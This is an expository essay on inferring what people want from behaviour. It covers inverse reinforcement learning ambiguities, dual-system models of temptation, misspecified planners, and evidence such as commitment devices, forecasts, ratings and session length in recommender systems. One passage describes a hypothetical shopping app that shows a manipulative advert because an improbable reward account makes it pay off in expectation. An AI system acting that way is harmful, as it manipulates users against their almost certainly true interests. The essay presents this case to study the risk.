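Inverse reinforcement learning has milder ambiguities too. Some are harmless, such as not knowing whether every reward should be doubled, since doubling leaves the best policy unchanged. Others disappear if the observer can watch a perfectly rational person in enough different surroundings. The ambiguity between planner and reward can remain even then, because the observer doesn't know how rational the person is in any of them.

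Rival explanations of the same behaviour can all be plausible. In an example from Armstrong and Mindermann, a poker player holds a full house that loses only if her opponent, Bob, has four tens. She calls. She may want money and have worked out that four tens are unlikely, or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win and have concluded from his confident play that he has them. The two reward functions are exact opposites in this hand, and both explain the call. We could learn more by watching her play when she knew Bob's cards, but Armstrong and Mindermann point out that reading people this way already relies on many normative assumptions.

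### How much an assistant could lose

Suppose an assistant has to act without knowing the person's true reward function. Its regret is the difference between the best result available and the one it achieves, both measured by that function. Whatever the assistant does, there is some reward function under which its regret is at least half the largest regret possible. Armstrong and Mindermann use this bound, which Everitt and colleagues proved for a similar problem in which the reward signal may be corrupted.

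Let R be the reward function with the widest gap, M, between the best and worst results the assistant could achieve. Under −R, the best and worst results change places. If the assistant's result is x below the best under R, it is M − x below the best under −R. These two regrets add up to M, so at least one is M/2 or more.

If the cafe is worth 1 to Alice and the donut −1, an assistant that steers her to the cafe has no regret. If the values are reversed, its regret is 2. Choosing by coin toss gives an expected regret of 1 in both cases, half the maximum, and no other strategy has a better worst case.

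This bound describes only the worst case. An assistant with good reason to think that Alice prefers the cafe can expect to do much better than a coin toss, but that reason has to come from something other than her policy, which fits both reward functions equally well.

### Why a preference for simple explanations does not help

The degenerate pairs look contrived, so one might hope that a prior favouring simple explanations would eliminate them. Armstrong and Mindermann measure a pair's complexity as the length of the shortest computer program that generates it (its Kolmogorov complexity).

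A program that generates a planner and a reward function can also generate the policy with one more short instruction, which applies the planner to the reward function. So no pair that fits Alice's behaviour can be much simpler than her policy. Each degenerate pair consists of her policy and a few lines of code, so the degenerate pairs are among the simplest that fit.

A sensible account of Alice would also have to specify her biases in detail, which takes extra code, say 20 bits. If the prior halves a pair's probability for each extra bit, a degenerate pair starts out about a million times more probable than the sensible one. Both predict her behaviour perfectly, so observing more of it never changes the odds.

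Simplicity can't even determine whether Alice likes or dislikes something. For any pair of planner and rewards that fits her behaviour, we can reverse the sign of every reward and have the planner reverse the signs back first. The new pair fits equally well and is only slightly longer. If Alice wants the cafe and gives in to temptation under the original pair, then under the new one she wants to avoid the cafe and her planner pursues the opposite of what she wants.

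Some of these results are more secure than others. The claim that any reward function fits any policy is a theorem, and so is the regret bound. The results about simplicity depend on the programming language, since someone could design one in which the sensible account is written as the single character "0". Armstrong and Mindermann therefore call a language reasonable if it can carry out a few basic operations, such as reversing signs or finding the largest of several numbers, within a fixed number of extra bits. They prove that in such a language the degenerate pairs are within that number of bits of the simplest pair, but how small the number has to be is a matter of intuition.

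They conjecture, but don't prove, that a sensible account must be more complex than the degenerate ones, and they support this with evidence that human irrationality is intricate. In one experiment they cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of a person would have to include many such details. The conjecture is plausible, but the argument that simplicity fails doesn't depend on it, because a prior based on simplicity would give no reason to prefer the sensible account even if it were as simple as the others.

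Changing the measure of simplicity doesn't seem to help either. Armstrong and Mindermann sketch a proof that similar results hold when the measure includes a program's running time. They also consider requiring the planner and the reward function to be about equally complex. This rules out the three pairs in the table, but using one degenerate pair in some states and another in the rest could get around it.

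An observer can exclude the degenerate pairs by assuming that people want something beyond whatever they happen to do, and that they get it more often than they would by chance. These assumptions are normative, though very weak. They don't resolve a more troublesome ambiguity in the dual-system model.

### Swapping the two systems

Changing which system counts as the person's own leaves the choice of a single snack unchanged. The same is true of whole policies when the fast system takes the person's real future choices into account. In that case, as Peysakhovich shows, the person maximises V₂ + ψV₁, and one line of algebra gives the swapped version:

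V₁ + (1/ψ)V₂ = (1/ψ)(V₂ + ψV₁)

The left-hand side describes a person whose own reward is V₁ and who faces a control cost of 1/ψ for overriding the patient system. It is the original formula multiplied by a positive constant, so it ranks all policies in the same order. If the person is Boltzmann-rational, multiplying β by ψ also keeps the probability of every action the same.

With the rewards from the kale and donut example, ψ = 3, and discount factors of 0.5 for the impatient system and 0.9 for the patient one, the values are:

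| Snack | Original, V₂ + 3V₁ | Swapped, V₁ + V₂/3 |
|---|---|---|
| Donut today | 2.00 | 0.67 |
| Kale today | 1.00 | 0.33 |
| Donut tomorrow | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| Kale tomorrow | 0.90 | 0.30 |

Each swapped value is a third of the original, so the swap changes neither day's choice. After the swap, however, the patient system is only a nagging conscience, too weak to prevent today's snack but strong enough to prevent tomorrow's.

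Assuming that people usually get what they want doesn't help us choose between the two versions, because the person makes one mistake in two choices under both: today's donut in the original and tomorrow's kale in the swapped version. The normative assumption that the patient system is the person's own may well be right for most dieters, but we can't establish it from their choice of snacks.

The swap doesn't generally work if the fast system wrongly expects its own plan to be followed, because the effort each step takes then depends on that mistaken expectation. It may also fail if people can pay to remove an option. A person with ψ = 1.5, who resists the donut with effort, would pay to have it removed if they took that later effort into account, as Peysakhovich suggests. In the swapped version, the person eats the kale without effort, so they would gain nothing from the donut's removal.

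A payment of this kind would be good evidence against the swapped version if the person's own system decides what to pay for. But an observer could equally suppose that the nagging conscience made the payment. The general theorem implies that some planner will always fit the behaviour.

### What agreement between people adds

Armstrong and Mindermann do not conclude that we can never know what other people want. People routinely judge one another's preferences and mistakes, and they often agree. Behaviour alone can't produce this agreement, so people must share normative assumptions. Armstrong and Mindermann hope that researchers can identify a small set of these assumptions and infer the rest from data.

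This is the best reply to their own theorem. If nearly everyone who watches someone spell "paer" concludes that the person meant "pear", an assistant that uses the same assumptions will usually be helpful. Researchers have tested most of the models of mistakes described earlier in roughly this way, by comparing them with human judgments.

However, people agree less when it is unclear whether someone endorses their own behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a study in which Americans and Indians gave systematically different explanations of the same behaviour. In another, people disagreed about which choices between gambles were rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument for the other side. Even the order of questions in a survey can affect how people assess their own values. We may be able to infer from shared assumptions that Alice wanted lunch, but not necessarily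 whether a small daily donut is a lapse or one of the pleasures of her life.

### What identification theorems identify

Another reply is to restrict the set of planners. Economists have recently proved that some models of inner conflict are identifiable, meaning that enough data determine their parts uniquely. These theorems don't contradict Armstrong and Mindermann, because they assume a particular form of planner.

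Masatlioglu and Vu (2025), in *Decision Making under Dual-System Thinking*, propose a model in which a deliberate system makes the choice with probability α and always picks the best option by its own ranking. Otherwise, an intuitive system picks at random, with probabilities proportional to a weight for each option:

P(x from menu S) = (1 − α) w(x) / Σ_y w(y) + α × [1 if x is the best option in S, otherwise 0]

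They prove that choices from every menu of two or three options determine α, the ranking and the weights uniquely.

An example with invented numbers shows how this can work. When Alice is offered a cafe meal, soup and a donut, she chooses them 60, 10 and 30 percent of the time. When she is offered only soup and a donut, she chooses soup 62.5 percent of the time. If the intuitive system made all her choices, she would still choose the donut three times as often as soup. Under the model, she doesn't because the deliberate system ranks the cafe meal first and soup second, so it switches to soup when the cafe meal is gone. The intuitive system would choose the donut over soup 75 percent of the time, but Alice chooses it only 37.5 percent of the time, so the intuitive system must make half of her choices, which gives α = 0.5.

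The theorem identifies a consistent ranking and how often it determines the choice, but not whether that ranking is Alice's considered view. Masatlioglu and Vu give other interpretations of the same formula, including one in which the person follows someone else's recommended ranking with probability α. The "deliberate" ranking would then belong to the recommender, such as a restaurant guide. The ranking could also come from habit, since habits can be very consistent, while the random part could be Alice trying to make up her mind. The model fitted one set of data on choices over time better than several standard models did, which is evidence for the formula but doesn't show which interpretation of its parts is correct.

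Time inconsistency poses a different problem, because a person's final choices don't show the plans they abandoned. Echenique and Tserenjigmid (2023), in *Revealed Preferences for Dynamically Inconsistent Models*, assume that an observer sees only the choices a person carries out, from several different sets of options. They work out which collections of these choices could come from a naive person and which from a sophisticated one.

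Echenique and Tserenjigmid also show that a test can be too lenient. An earlier method checked whether a consumer's spending over time satisfied the equations that hold at the best choice for a sophisticated person who overvalues the present. They prove that some spending passes this check even though no such person would choose it. With three periods, if prices fall over time and the first fall is proportionally larger than the second, any pattern with some spending in every period will pass. An observer who relied on the check could find present bias in almost anyone who shopped at those prices.

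Naivety and sophistication each have conditions that can rule them out as explanations of someone's choices. These conditions don't determine whether the person endorses their earlier or later preferences.

*Directional Revision under Two-Horizon Deliberation* (Ertemel, 2026) considers an observer who sees a person's choices before and after something prompts them to think harder about long-term consequences. The facts and the options stay the same. The only restriction is that any change of mind must favour the option with the better long-term consequences.

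Suppose Alice normally ranks soup first, the donut second and the cafe meal third, while the long-term consequences are best for the cafe meal, then soup, then the donut. Her preference for soup over the donut will not reverse on reflection, because soup is also better in the long term. Her other two preferences may reverse. This leaves three of the six possible rankings, and the observer can predict only that, after reflection, she won't choose the donut when all three options are available.

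Ertemel's theorem identifies as much of the reflective ranking as the assumptions allow and leaves the rest open. Ertemel also doesn't assume that a revised choice corrects an error. Prompting Alice to think about her health could make her choices more considered, or it could just make health more salient than her other considerations.

### When the assumed planner is slightly wrong

An identification theorem is useful only if the person behaves as the model assumes, and nobody has an exact model of a human planner. How much this matters depends on the kind of error in the model.

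Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, work out when assuming the wrong planner is harmless. One of their standards requires the inferred reward function to rank all policies in the same order as the true one. Given unlimited data, a wrong planner meets this standard only if the person behaves exactly as the assumed planner would with some reward function that gives the same ranking as the true one.

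Getting β wrong can be harmless, because only the product of β and the rewards affects behaviour, so a wrong β rescales the inferred rewards without changing their ranking. It did cause trouble in the two-shop example, where the observer had fixed the penalty for each step and saw only a few steps. Ignoring temptation, however, can reverse the ranking. An observer who assumes a single reward function and sees only today's snacks would infer that the donut is worth 2 and the kale 1, which is the wrong order if the patient system's rewards are the true ones.

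Researchers disagree about how worrying small errors are. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) show in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* that when actions vary continuously, such as how hard to press a pedal, an arbitrarily small error in the planner can cause a very large error in the inferred reward. Their proof constructs a person who differs from the assumed planner only at the exact actions the observer happened to see. Real people are unlikely to differ from the planner in this way.

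The good news requires a condition called strong log-concavity. Roughly, raising the reward for chocolate must never make someone who already prefers chocolate switch to vanilla. Then

expected squared error in the reward ≤ (2/c) × D

where D is the average difference between the person's real action probabilities and the assumed ones, in the states the person visits, and c is a constant that is larger when the condition holds more strongly. A better model of the person therefore guarantees a tighter limit on the error. But Hong and colleagues found a simple navigation problem in which the condition fails.

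They also tested this with data from ten people playing Lunar Lander, who tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. As the researchers mixed more of the players' real behaviour into the assumed planner, the inferred reward steadily improved. This is reassuring, but the test was fairly easy. The unknown reward was a single number, the position of the landing pad, and the researchers improved the planners by mixing in a program trained to imitate the players. An observer of Alice has no such program for each thing she might want.

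Skalse and Abate (2024) are less optimistic in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*. They object that Hong and colleagues assume that only one reward function fits the data best, which is usually false. They also object to measuring error by the numerical distance between rewards. If the cafe is worth 10 and the donut 6, doubling both values changes the numbers a lot without affecting any choice. If they are worth 6.1 and 6, swapping the values barely changes the numbers but reverses the preference. Skalse and Abate instead use a measure based on how reward functions rank policies, and conclude that very mild errors in the planner can lead to very large errors in the inferred reward.

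These results are compatible. Hong and colleagues show that errors can stay small under favourable conditions, and Skalse and Abate show that we can't count on this in general. Skalse and Abate's result matters more for someone building an assistant, since it's hard to check whether the conditions hold for a particular person.

Large errors in the planner harm inference. In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) simulated observers who knew what kind of irrationality they were watching and observers who always assumed Boltzmann-rationality. The wrong assumption did far more damage than the irrationality itself. In one example, a short-sighted walker heads for a reward at the bottom of a grid because a reward at the top is too far ahead to see. The Boltzmann observer concludes that the bottom reward can't be much smaller than the top one. According to Hong and colleagues, the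 same study found that rewards can be easier to infer from a known irrationality than from perfect rationality.

An observer can also be wrong about which options the person had. Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2021) study this problem in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*. If Alice's cafe is closed for a private party and the observer doesn't know it, the observer will count every donut she buys as evidence that she prefers donuts. Skalse and Abate describe such errors as catastrophic in some cases.

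Learning the planner from data would avoid having to guess it. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) tried this in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, using a person's behaviour across similar tasks. Hong and colleagues summarise the result as showing that learning the planner is difficult without prior knowledge. The theorem about planners and rewards would lead us to expect this. Reddy and colleagues inferred people's misunderstandings, but only by using tasks with known rewards.

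### Whether there is a consistent chooser to find

All these studies assume that the person has a true reward function. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016) challenge a similar assumption in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*. They argue that behavioural economists often picture a person as a rational chooser inside an error-prone psychological shell, and try to recover the inner chooser's preferences by removing the errors. But psychology gives little reason to believe that the inner chooser exists. Even without lapses of attention or mistakes in reasoning, the person's preferences might still depend on how the options are presented.

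Sunstein's example of Mary, who is happy with whichever health plan is the default, illustrates this objection. She doesn't need to have misunderstood either plan. An inverse planner would infer that she values low cost if she kept the cheap plan and good coverage if she kept the expensive one, but neither preference would have existed before the default was set.

One reply is that a reward function can be a useful summary even if nothing in the person's head corresponds to it. Peysakhovich says that when he talks about what the two systems desire, he does not mean that little people are fighting inside someone's head. This is a good defence of using such models to predict behaviour, but a less convincing one of using them to measure what is good for someone, because it is not obvious why a useful summary should override what the person chooses.

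One could also accept the objection in only some cases. A smoker who has wanted to quit for years, regardless of mood or how the question is worded, has a stable preference that their smoking frustrates, while Mary has no such preference. An observer could keep only the comparisons that hold up across different circumstances and leave the others open, much as Ertemel does with choices before and after reflection. This partial ranking might still be enough to help the smoker. The observer would also need a way to report that a person has no settled preference, which a single reward function can't express.

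### A test to run before helping

Behaviour can't rule out every rival account, but a practitioner can check whether the rivals matter for the decision. The first step is to list planner and reward pairs. For someone like Alice, the list should include temptation, habit, false beliefs and a plain preference for donuts, along with the swapped version of any dual-system model. The practitioner should leave out degenerate pairs only after writing down the assumption that excludes them.

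Next, the practitioner checks how well each pair predicts behaviour not used to fit it, and keeps the pairs that predict about as well as the best one. For each remaining pair, they work out what the person would do under each possible kind of help, and how good the result would be according to that pair's reward function.

Take the person with ψ = 3 again, and suppose the assistant can help with tomorrow's snack. It can do nothing, let the person commit to kale today, or arrange for a fruit tart that both systems value at 1. Leaving aside discounting and the effort of self-control, the results are:

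| Help | Snack eaten tomorrow | Value if the patient system's reward is the true one | Value if the impatient system's reward is the true one |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Donut | −1 | 1 |
| Commitment to kale | Kale | 1 | 0 |
| Fruit tart | Tart | 1 | 1 |

The two accounts disagree about the commitment to kale, so an assistant that offers this commitment relies on a normative assumption, however many snack choices it has observed. Both accounts rank the tart at least as high as any other option. If no other accounts remain, the assistant can therefore arrange for the tart without deciding which system reflects the person's endorsed goals.

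An unlikely account of what a person wants can cause harm even when it is given a low probability. Armstrong and Mindermann show that an assistant able to influence people may act on an improbable reward function if the potential gain is large enough. Suppose a shopping app assigns a 99 percent probability to Alice wanting to spend little, and 1 percent to her truly wanting whatever she buys after a manipulative advert. Leaving her alone is worth 10 on either account. Showing her the advert is worth 5 if she wants to spend little and 1,000 on the unlikely account. The advert's expected value is 0.99 × 5 + 0.01 × 1,000 = 14.95, which is more than 10, so the app shows it, and her purchases then fit the unlikely account perfectly. A designer who saw the two accounts side by side would see that the advert makes Alice worse off on the one that is almost certainly right.

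## Gathering evidence of endorsement beyond everyday choices

Alice's lunches fit more than one account of what she approves of, but she leaves other evidence too. She may order ahead, block the donut shop's app, say what she is trying to do, guess how much she will like a meal, or regret it afterwards. If e is a new piece of evidence and h is a hypothesis about her, the observer adds one term to the calculation:

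P(h | actions, e) ∝ P(e | h, actions) × P(actions | h) × P(h)

The new term is the probability that she would say or do e if h were true. To estimate it, the observer needs an assumption about how people produce plans, answers and ratings, just as inferring a goal from a walk requires a planner. Saying "I want to eat better" is also behaviour, so the theorem about planners and reward functions applies to it. The new evidence is still useful because it comes from other moments and is subject to different errors.

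The examples below use invented numbers. Alice either endorses the cafe but is tempted by donuts, or endorses the donuts. The observer initially considers these two possibilities equally likely.

### Choices made in advance

If an endorsed goal is one a person chooses while the temptation is still some way off, a lunch order placed in the morning is direct evidence of it. The Boltzmann rule gives the likelihood of the order, using the value each meal has for the person at that distance. With the values from the start of her walk, a tempted Alice orders the cafe meal with probability 0.68, as before. If a plain donut-lover would order it with probability 0.2, the order multiplies the odds that Alice endorses the cafe by 3.4.

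It is easy to order a worthy film when you don't have to watch it yet. In *Recommendation and Temptation*, Anwar, Dhillon and Schoenebeck (2025) recall that one of them joined Netflix when it still posted DVDs and first ordered *Lawrence of Arabia*, which lasts nearly four hours. The researcher returned the disc unwatched four months later, but finally saw the film on a 15-hour flight. Watching it then suggests that the original order was sincere, though someone with so little else to do might have watched almost anything. Anwar and colleagues also cite a study by Milkman and colleagues of Quickflix, a DVD rental service, which found a similar gap between the films customers put in their queues and the order in which they watched them.

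People also change their minds for good reasons. If the weather turns cold and Alice swaps her salad for soup, an observer who treats every abandoned plan as a lapse will misread her. The model should assign a change of mind a separate probability from a lapse, and raise that probability if she has learned something since she ordered.

A commitment device is stronger evidence because the person gives up some freedom to get it. Suppose Alice blocks donut orders on her phone if

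p × L > F

where p is the probability that she expects to give in, L is what giving in would cost her by her present standards, and F is what it is worth to her to keep the option. Let L be 10 and F be 5. The naive Alice of the earlier example expected to give in with probability 0.32, so she sees an expected loss of 3.2 and doesn't bother with a block. Someone with the same rewards who foresees the real probability, 0.97, sees an expected loss of 9.7 and sets one. If we apply the Boltzmann rule to the difference between the two sides, with β = 1, the probabilities of setting a block are 0.14 and 0.99. Setting a block is therefore good evidence of a conflict, but failing to set one is only weak evidence that there is none.

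Allcott, Gentzkow and Song tested such devices in *Digital Addiction* (2022) by letting people set phone screen-time limits that they could not easily override. Brown reports in *Recommended Selves* (2026) that 78 percent of participants set binding limits and kept using them through the final weeks, though nobody paid them to. Screen time fell by 22 minutes a day, or 16 percent, over 12 weeks.

Curiosity is an unlikely explanation for the limits, because people kept them for so long. The size of the fall implies that participants had been spending about two and a quarter hours a day on their screens and gave up less than half an hour, so an assistant that blocked their phones altogether would have misread them badly. The other 22 percent may have been content with their habits or may have failed to foresee them, and we can't tell which from the absence of a limit.

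People can also set limits to please a partner, or because they like to settle things early, like the players who closed off one of two equally good restaurants. A block that Alice sets privately and renews after it has stopped her a few times is better evidence of her endorsed goals than one she sets once in front of a friend.

### Asking people what they want

On Frankfurt's reading, the observer needs to know whether Alice wants her desire for the cafe to be the one that moves her. The obvious way to find out is to ask, but she may give the answer that she thinks people approve of. Suppose she does this with probability s, whatever she really wants, and otherwise answers candidly:

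P(says cafe | h) = s + (1 − s) × P(candid answer is cafe | h)

Suppose her candid answer is "cafe" with probability 0.9 if she endorses the cafe and 0.1 if she endorses the donuts. With no social pressure, hearing "cafe" multiplies the odds that she endorses the cafe by 9. With s = 0.5, the probabilities of hearing "cafe" rise to 0.95 and 0.55, so that answer multiplies the odds by only 1.7. But hearing "donuts" still multiplies the odds that she endorses the donuts by 9, because she gives that answer only when she is being candid. An observer should therefore give extra weight to answers that go against social pressure.

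The timing of the question matters too. If an assistant asks Alice what she wants while she is smelling the donuts, her answer may only restate the choice she would make at that moment. Asking her in the morning as well would at least show whether her answer depends on the time of day.

A question can also create the aim the observer meant to measure. Brown imagines a lawyer who chose her career to please her parents and finds it frustrating. She works out that she would rather be a painter only after a colleague asks whether she had always seen herself as a lawyer. Her new aim may be sincere, and Brown thinks forming aims this way is part of becoming oneself. But if the colleague had asked about teaching instead, she might have given a different answer.

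Most stated aims are too vague to act on directly. *CTRL-Rec*, a method by Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2025), turns requests such as "Never recommend me war movies" into scores for particular films. An ordinary recommender gives each item a score based mainly on how likely the user is to click, like or share it. CTRL-Rec adds a term for the request:

score = engagement score + w × v

where v estimates how well the item satisfies the request and w is the weight on the stated aim. A language model supplies example judgments of v, and a smaller calculation learns to imitate them, so that the system can respond to a new request at once.

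Suppose someone asks for long history documentaries but usually watches short clips. A documentary scores 0.2 for engagement and 0.9 for matching the request, while a clip scores 0.6 and 0.1. If the ranking adds w times the request score to the engagement score, the documentary ranks first only when w is more than 0.5. Choosing w means deciding how much a stated aim should count against past behaviour. Carroll and colleagues note that platforms usually set such weights by testing different versions on their users. A platform that keeps whichever version gets the most clicks is using clicks to decide how much stated aims count. Carroll and colleagues also suggest that users could choose the weight themselves.

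In a study with 19 users of Letterboxd, a film-rating site, CTRL-Rec significantly increased users' sense of control and their satisfaction with the recommendations, compared with the usual controls, without reducing engagement. This is encouraging, but 19 film enthusiasts are a small and unusual group, and a film request rarely involves much inner conflict. The study supports the claim that people like being able to ask for what they want, but it gives much less evidence about whether they endorse the results a month later.

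Larger platforms already offer buttons such as "See less often", but Carroll and colleagues cite research showing that people seldom use these controls and that the controls often don't work. An observer therefore shouldn't assume that people who don't use them are content with what they are shown.

In a Twitter experiment cited by Anwar and colleagues, Milli and colleagues compared the two kinds of evidence more directly. Political tweets chosen based on users' stated preferences left users more satisfied and with fewer negative emotions than tweets chosen for engagement.

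### Forecasts, ratings and regret

Alice may also be able to predict how she will feel about a donut after eating it. Her forecast is relevant to the hindsight reading of endorsement because it is a guess about her own later judgment. The observer can treat it as a noisy measurement of that judgment and estimate the noise by comparing her earlier forecasts with her ratings. Suppose she would later give the donut 2 stars under the cafe hypothesis and 4.5 under the donut hypothesis, and her forecasts are normally distributed around her later rating with a standard deviation of 1. A forecast of 3 stars then multiplies the odds for the cafe hypothesis by about 1.9.

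Psychologists have found that people tend to overestimate how strongly and for how long they will react to events, which is a reason to distrust such forecasts. In one study, people predicted their own reaction to an event more accurately from a stranger's report of how they had reacted than from information about the event itself. Recommender systems similarly predict what a person will like from what similar people liked.

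*You Know What You Will Like* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) tested people's forecasts of their own film ratings against recommenders' predictions. For about a year, MovieLens, a non-commercial film site, asked members on its homepage how they would rate films they said they hadn't seen. The researchers found 551 forecasts, made by 277 members, where the member rated the film at least a day later. They compared these forecasts with the site's own predictions and those of models trained on up to 33 million ratings.

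| Forecaster | Correlation with the later rating | Average error in stars | Pairs of films in the right order |
|---|---|---|---|
| The member | 0.69 | 0.61 | 72% |
| Best trained model | 0.59 | 0.72 | 66% |
| MovieLens | 0.34 | 0.84 | 56% |

The best trained model here is the one with the highest correlation, though another trained model put 67 percent of pairs in the right order. Members predicted their own ratings clearly better than every model did. Their lead over the trained models in ordering one member's films was small enough to be due to chance. Adding a member's forecast for a film to all the data the models used reduced the mean squared error by 26 percent, and forecasts about other films could not replace it.

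Making a forecast might have influenced the later rating, so Chen and colleagues looked at 238 cases in which a member had rated a film at least a month earlier, apparently forgot it, and then said they had not seen it and forecast their rating. These forecasts could not have affected the ratings, and they still correlated with them at 0.67. On these old and popular films, however, the machines predicted the ratings as well as the members did, or slightly better.

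Selection is harder to rule out. Members later rated only 2.1 percent of the films they made forecasts about. They rated 10.2 percent of those they expected to give five stars, but only 0.6 percent of those they expected to give one. Weighting the sample to correct for observed differences left the members ahead, but the correction can't account for reasons the site did not record. People also answered only 1.2 percent of the prompts, so those who answered may know their own taste unusually well.

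This is good evidence that film enthusiasts know something about their future ratings that their past ratings don't contain. It doesn't show that they endorse what they rate highly, because someone can correctly predict that they will give a silly film four stars and still wish they spent their evenings differently. An observer who wants to know what people endorse has to ask about that directly, with a question such as "Will you be glad tomorrow that you watched this?"

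Ratings after the event raise the same problem, which Anwar and colleagues make explicit. In their model every item has a temptation, its immediate pull, and an enrichment, which is whatever the person really wants to maximise. People choose the item with the highest

λ_C × enrichment + (1 − λ_C) × temptation

and their ratings depend on the same two quantities with a different weight, λ_F. The central assumption is that λ_F is larger than λ_C, because people reflect more when they rate something than when they choose it.

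Suppose the donut has an enrichment of 2 and a temptation of 8, while the cafe meal has an enrichment of 7 and a temptation of 2. With λ_C = 0.3, the donut scores 6.2 and the cafe meal 3.5, so Alice chooses the donut. With λ_F = 0.8, the donut scores 3.2 and the cafe meal 6.0, so she rates the cafe meal higher. If choices and ratings were on the same scale, the observer could subtract each option's choice score from its rating score and find that the donut drops by 3 on reflection and the cafe meal gains 2.5, but in practice a star rating gives only a rough order.

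Even with perfect scores, we could not tell which quantity is which. If we swap their labels, as we did with the two systems in the snack example, and replace each λ with 1 − λ, every choice and rating stays the same. We can choose between the two versions only by assuming that λ_F is larger. This assumption is reasonable for a rating given the next day, but less so for one given while the credits roll.

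In simulations and on MovieLens data, a recommender built on this model consistently outperformed both one that assumed people choose what they value and one that recommended only the most enriching items. Recommending only the most enriching items fails because a recommendation does no good if the person picks something else. These tests can't independently confirm that the model has found what people really want, because nobody observes enrichment directly.

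People also defend what they have just done. Suppose Alice says after lunch that she is glad she had the donut. If she endorses donuts, she would say this with probability 0.8. If she endorses the cafe, the observer might put the probability at 0.05 assuming she is candid, but at 0.2 after allowing for rationalisation. Her remark then favours the donut by 4 to 1 instead of 16 to 1. People's ratings can also shift towards a number already on the screen, and they are noisy even without one. When MovieLens members rated the same film twice, typically three years apart, they gave the same number of stars only 49 percent of the time. A single expression of regret is therefore weak evidence, because Alice may have been in a bad mood, but regret after most donuts is less likely to be due to a passing mood.

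### Long sessions and return visits

Online platforms collect far more clicks and viewing times than ratings, so they often treat time spent as a sign of value. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) compares such a platform to a party host who sees a guest empty a bowl of potato chips. The guest may love the chips, or may hope the host will move the bowl out of reach.

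In Kleinberg and colleagues' model, a person watches items one after another and, for each one, gives up W, the value of whatever they would otherwise be doing. Each item is worth v on average while the person still has a reflective interest in watching, and that interest continues after each item with probability q. With probability p, which Kleinberg and colleagues call "moreishness", an item appeals to the fast system enough that the person goes straight on to the next. The reflective system can end the session only when this doesn't happen.

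The reflective system is interested for 1/(1 − q) items on average. The fast system then holds the person for another p/(1 − p) items, which bring no benefit. So, for a person who visits at all,

average session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

average value = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

If the value would be negative, the reflective system stays away altogether. With v = 2 and W = 1:

| Content | q | p | Items per session | Value per session |
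|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.80 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Holds real interest for longer | 0.89 | 0 | 9 | 9 |
| More moreish | 0.80 | 0.80 | 9 | 1 |
| More moreish still | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0 | 0 |

A nine-item session can be worth either 9 or 1 to the person, so its value can't be inferred from its length alone. If a platform kept raising moreishness, sessions would keep getting longer until the person suddenly quit. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that, when only moreishness varies, the content that maximises session length gives the person a value of exactly zero.

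Long sessions can be misleading evidence of endorsement even without temptation. Someone may spend an hour watching a series of instructional videos because it takes that long to explain what a short one could have covered in five minutes.

A little extra evidence can separate these cases. If people tell the platform they wanted to watch five items but they watched nine, the excess of four implies that p = 0.8. If satisfaction first rises with session length and then falls, the content is probably valuable but hard to stop watching. A suggested break should make little difference to someone who is still interested, but someone who kept watching only out of inertia will often leave. If more users choose to add breaks to their feeds as sessions get longer, the extra time is probably unwelcome.

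These inferences depend on several assumptions. Kleinberg and colleagues explicitly treat the reflective system's preferences as the real ones, so the model can't test that assumption. The person must also correctly estimate what a visit will be worth, and the reflective system must control the decision to visit. If it doesn't, people could keep coming back to a platform that makes them worse off.

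A proposal by Agarwal and colleagues (2024) rests on the same assumption. Anwar and colleagues describe it as using the probability that a user returns as a sign of long-term satisfaction. This is appealing because someone deciding whether to open an app is further from its temptations than someone deciding whether to watch one more clip. Returning is therefore a kind of advance choice, and platforms already record it.

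To get a likelihood, we can apply the Boltzmann rule to a choice between visiting, worth the average value of a session, and staying away, worth zero. With β = 0.5, a person whose sessions are worth 9 returns on a given day with probability 0.99, and one whose sessions are worth 1 returns with probability 0.62. A day's absence would favour the lower value by 34 to 1. If an unrelated reason, such as being busy, keeps either person away one day in ten, the ratio falls to 4 to 1.

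Returns can mislead in ways that more data won't correct. Frankfurt's unwilling addict returns to the drug every day. Customers may also return out of habit or because they have nothing better to do. A friend's link can bring someone to a video before they have decided to visit. Kleinberg and colleagues note that their model leaves out how past consumption of an addictive substance changes what a person later enjoys, and that habit may play a major role in overuse. So returns are better evidence of value for a film service that people can easily leave than for anything that is painful to leave.

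### Whether behaviour can reveal second-order preferences

Brown argues that choosing better statistics would not solve these problems. Recommenders cannot track what people want to want, he says, because they rely mainly on behavioural data, from which such preferences "cannot be inferred". He draws on an argument by the economist Amartya Sen. An observer who sees someone light a cigarette can't tell whether the smoker is enjoying a well-earned reward or feeling ashamed of having bought another pack. Sen thought that we need introspection and discussion as well as observation.

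Brown then imagines skipping one video and watching the next for twelve seconds. He might have enjoyed it and want more like it. It might have caught his eye even though he has no preference between the two. He might think it was a waste of time and prefer the one he skipped, or think both were and want something else. His spouse might have started talking to him, or he might have watched it out of hatred. A system whose only data is the twelve seconds of viewing can't distinguish these cases, and will probably show him more videos like it.

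This is a convincing objection to viewing time. In *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms*, Lerman (2026) argues that the problem may be worse than ordinary noise. Fast, emotional reactions are more frequent and more consistent than considered judgments, so a system trained to predict behaviour learns mostly about those reactions. Collecting more clicks would then increase its confidence in the wrong conclusion. Lerman's position paper doesn't measure this effect, but the argument is plausible. It supports her recommendation that researchers distinguish what people do from what they prefer and value, and ask them directly about their preferences and values.

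The claim is too strong if it covers all behaviour. Setting a screen-time limit and answering a survey are both behaviour, and Brown himself cites the limits in Allcott and colleagues' experiment as evidence that people fail to act on their second-order desires. It is useful to distinguish acts that express a person's attitude to their own desires, such as blocking an app, from acts that could come from the desire alone, such as opening it.

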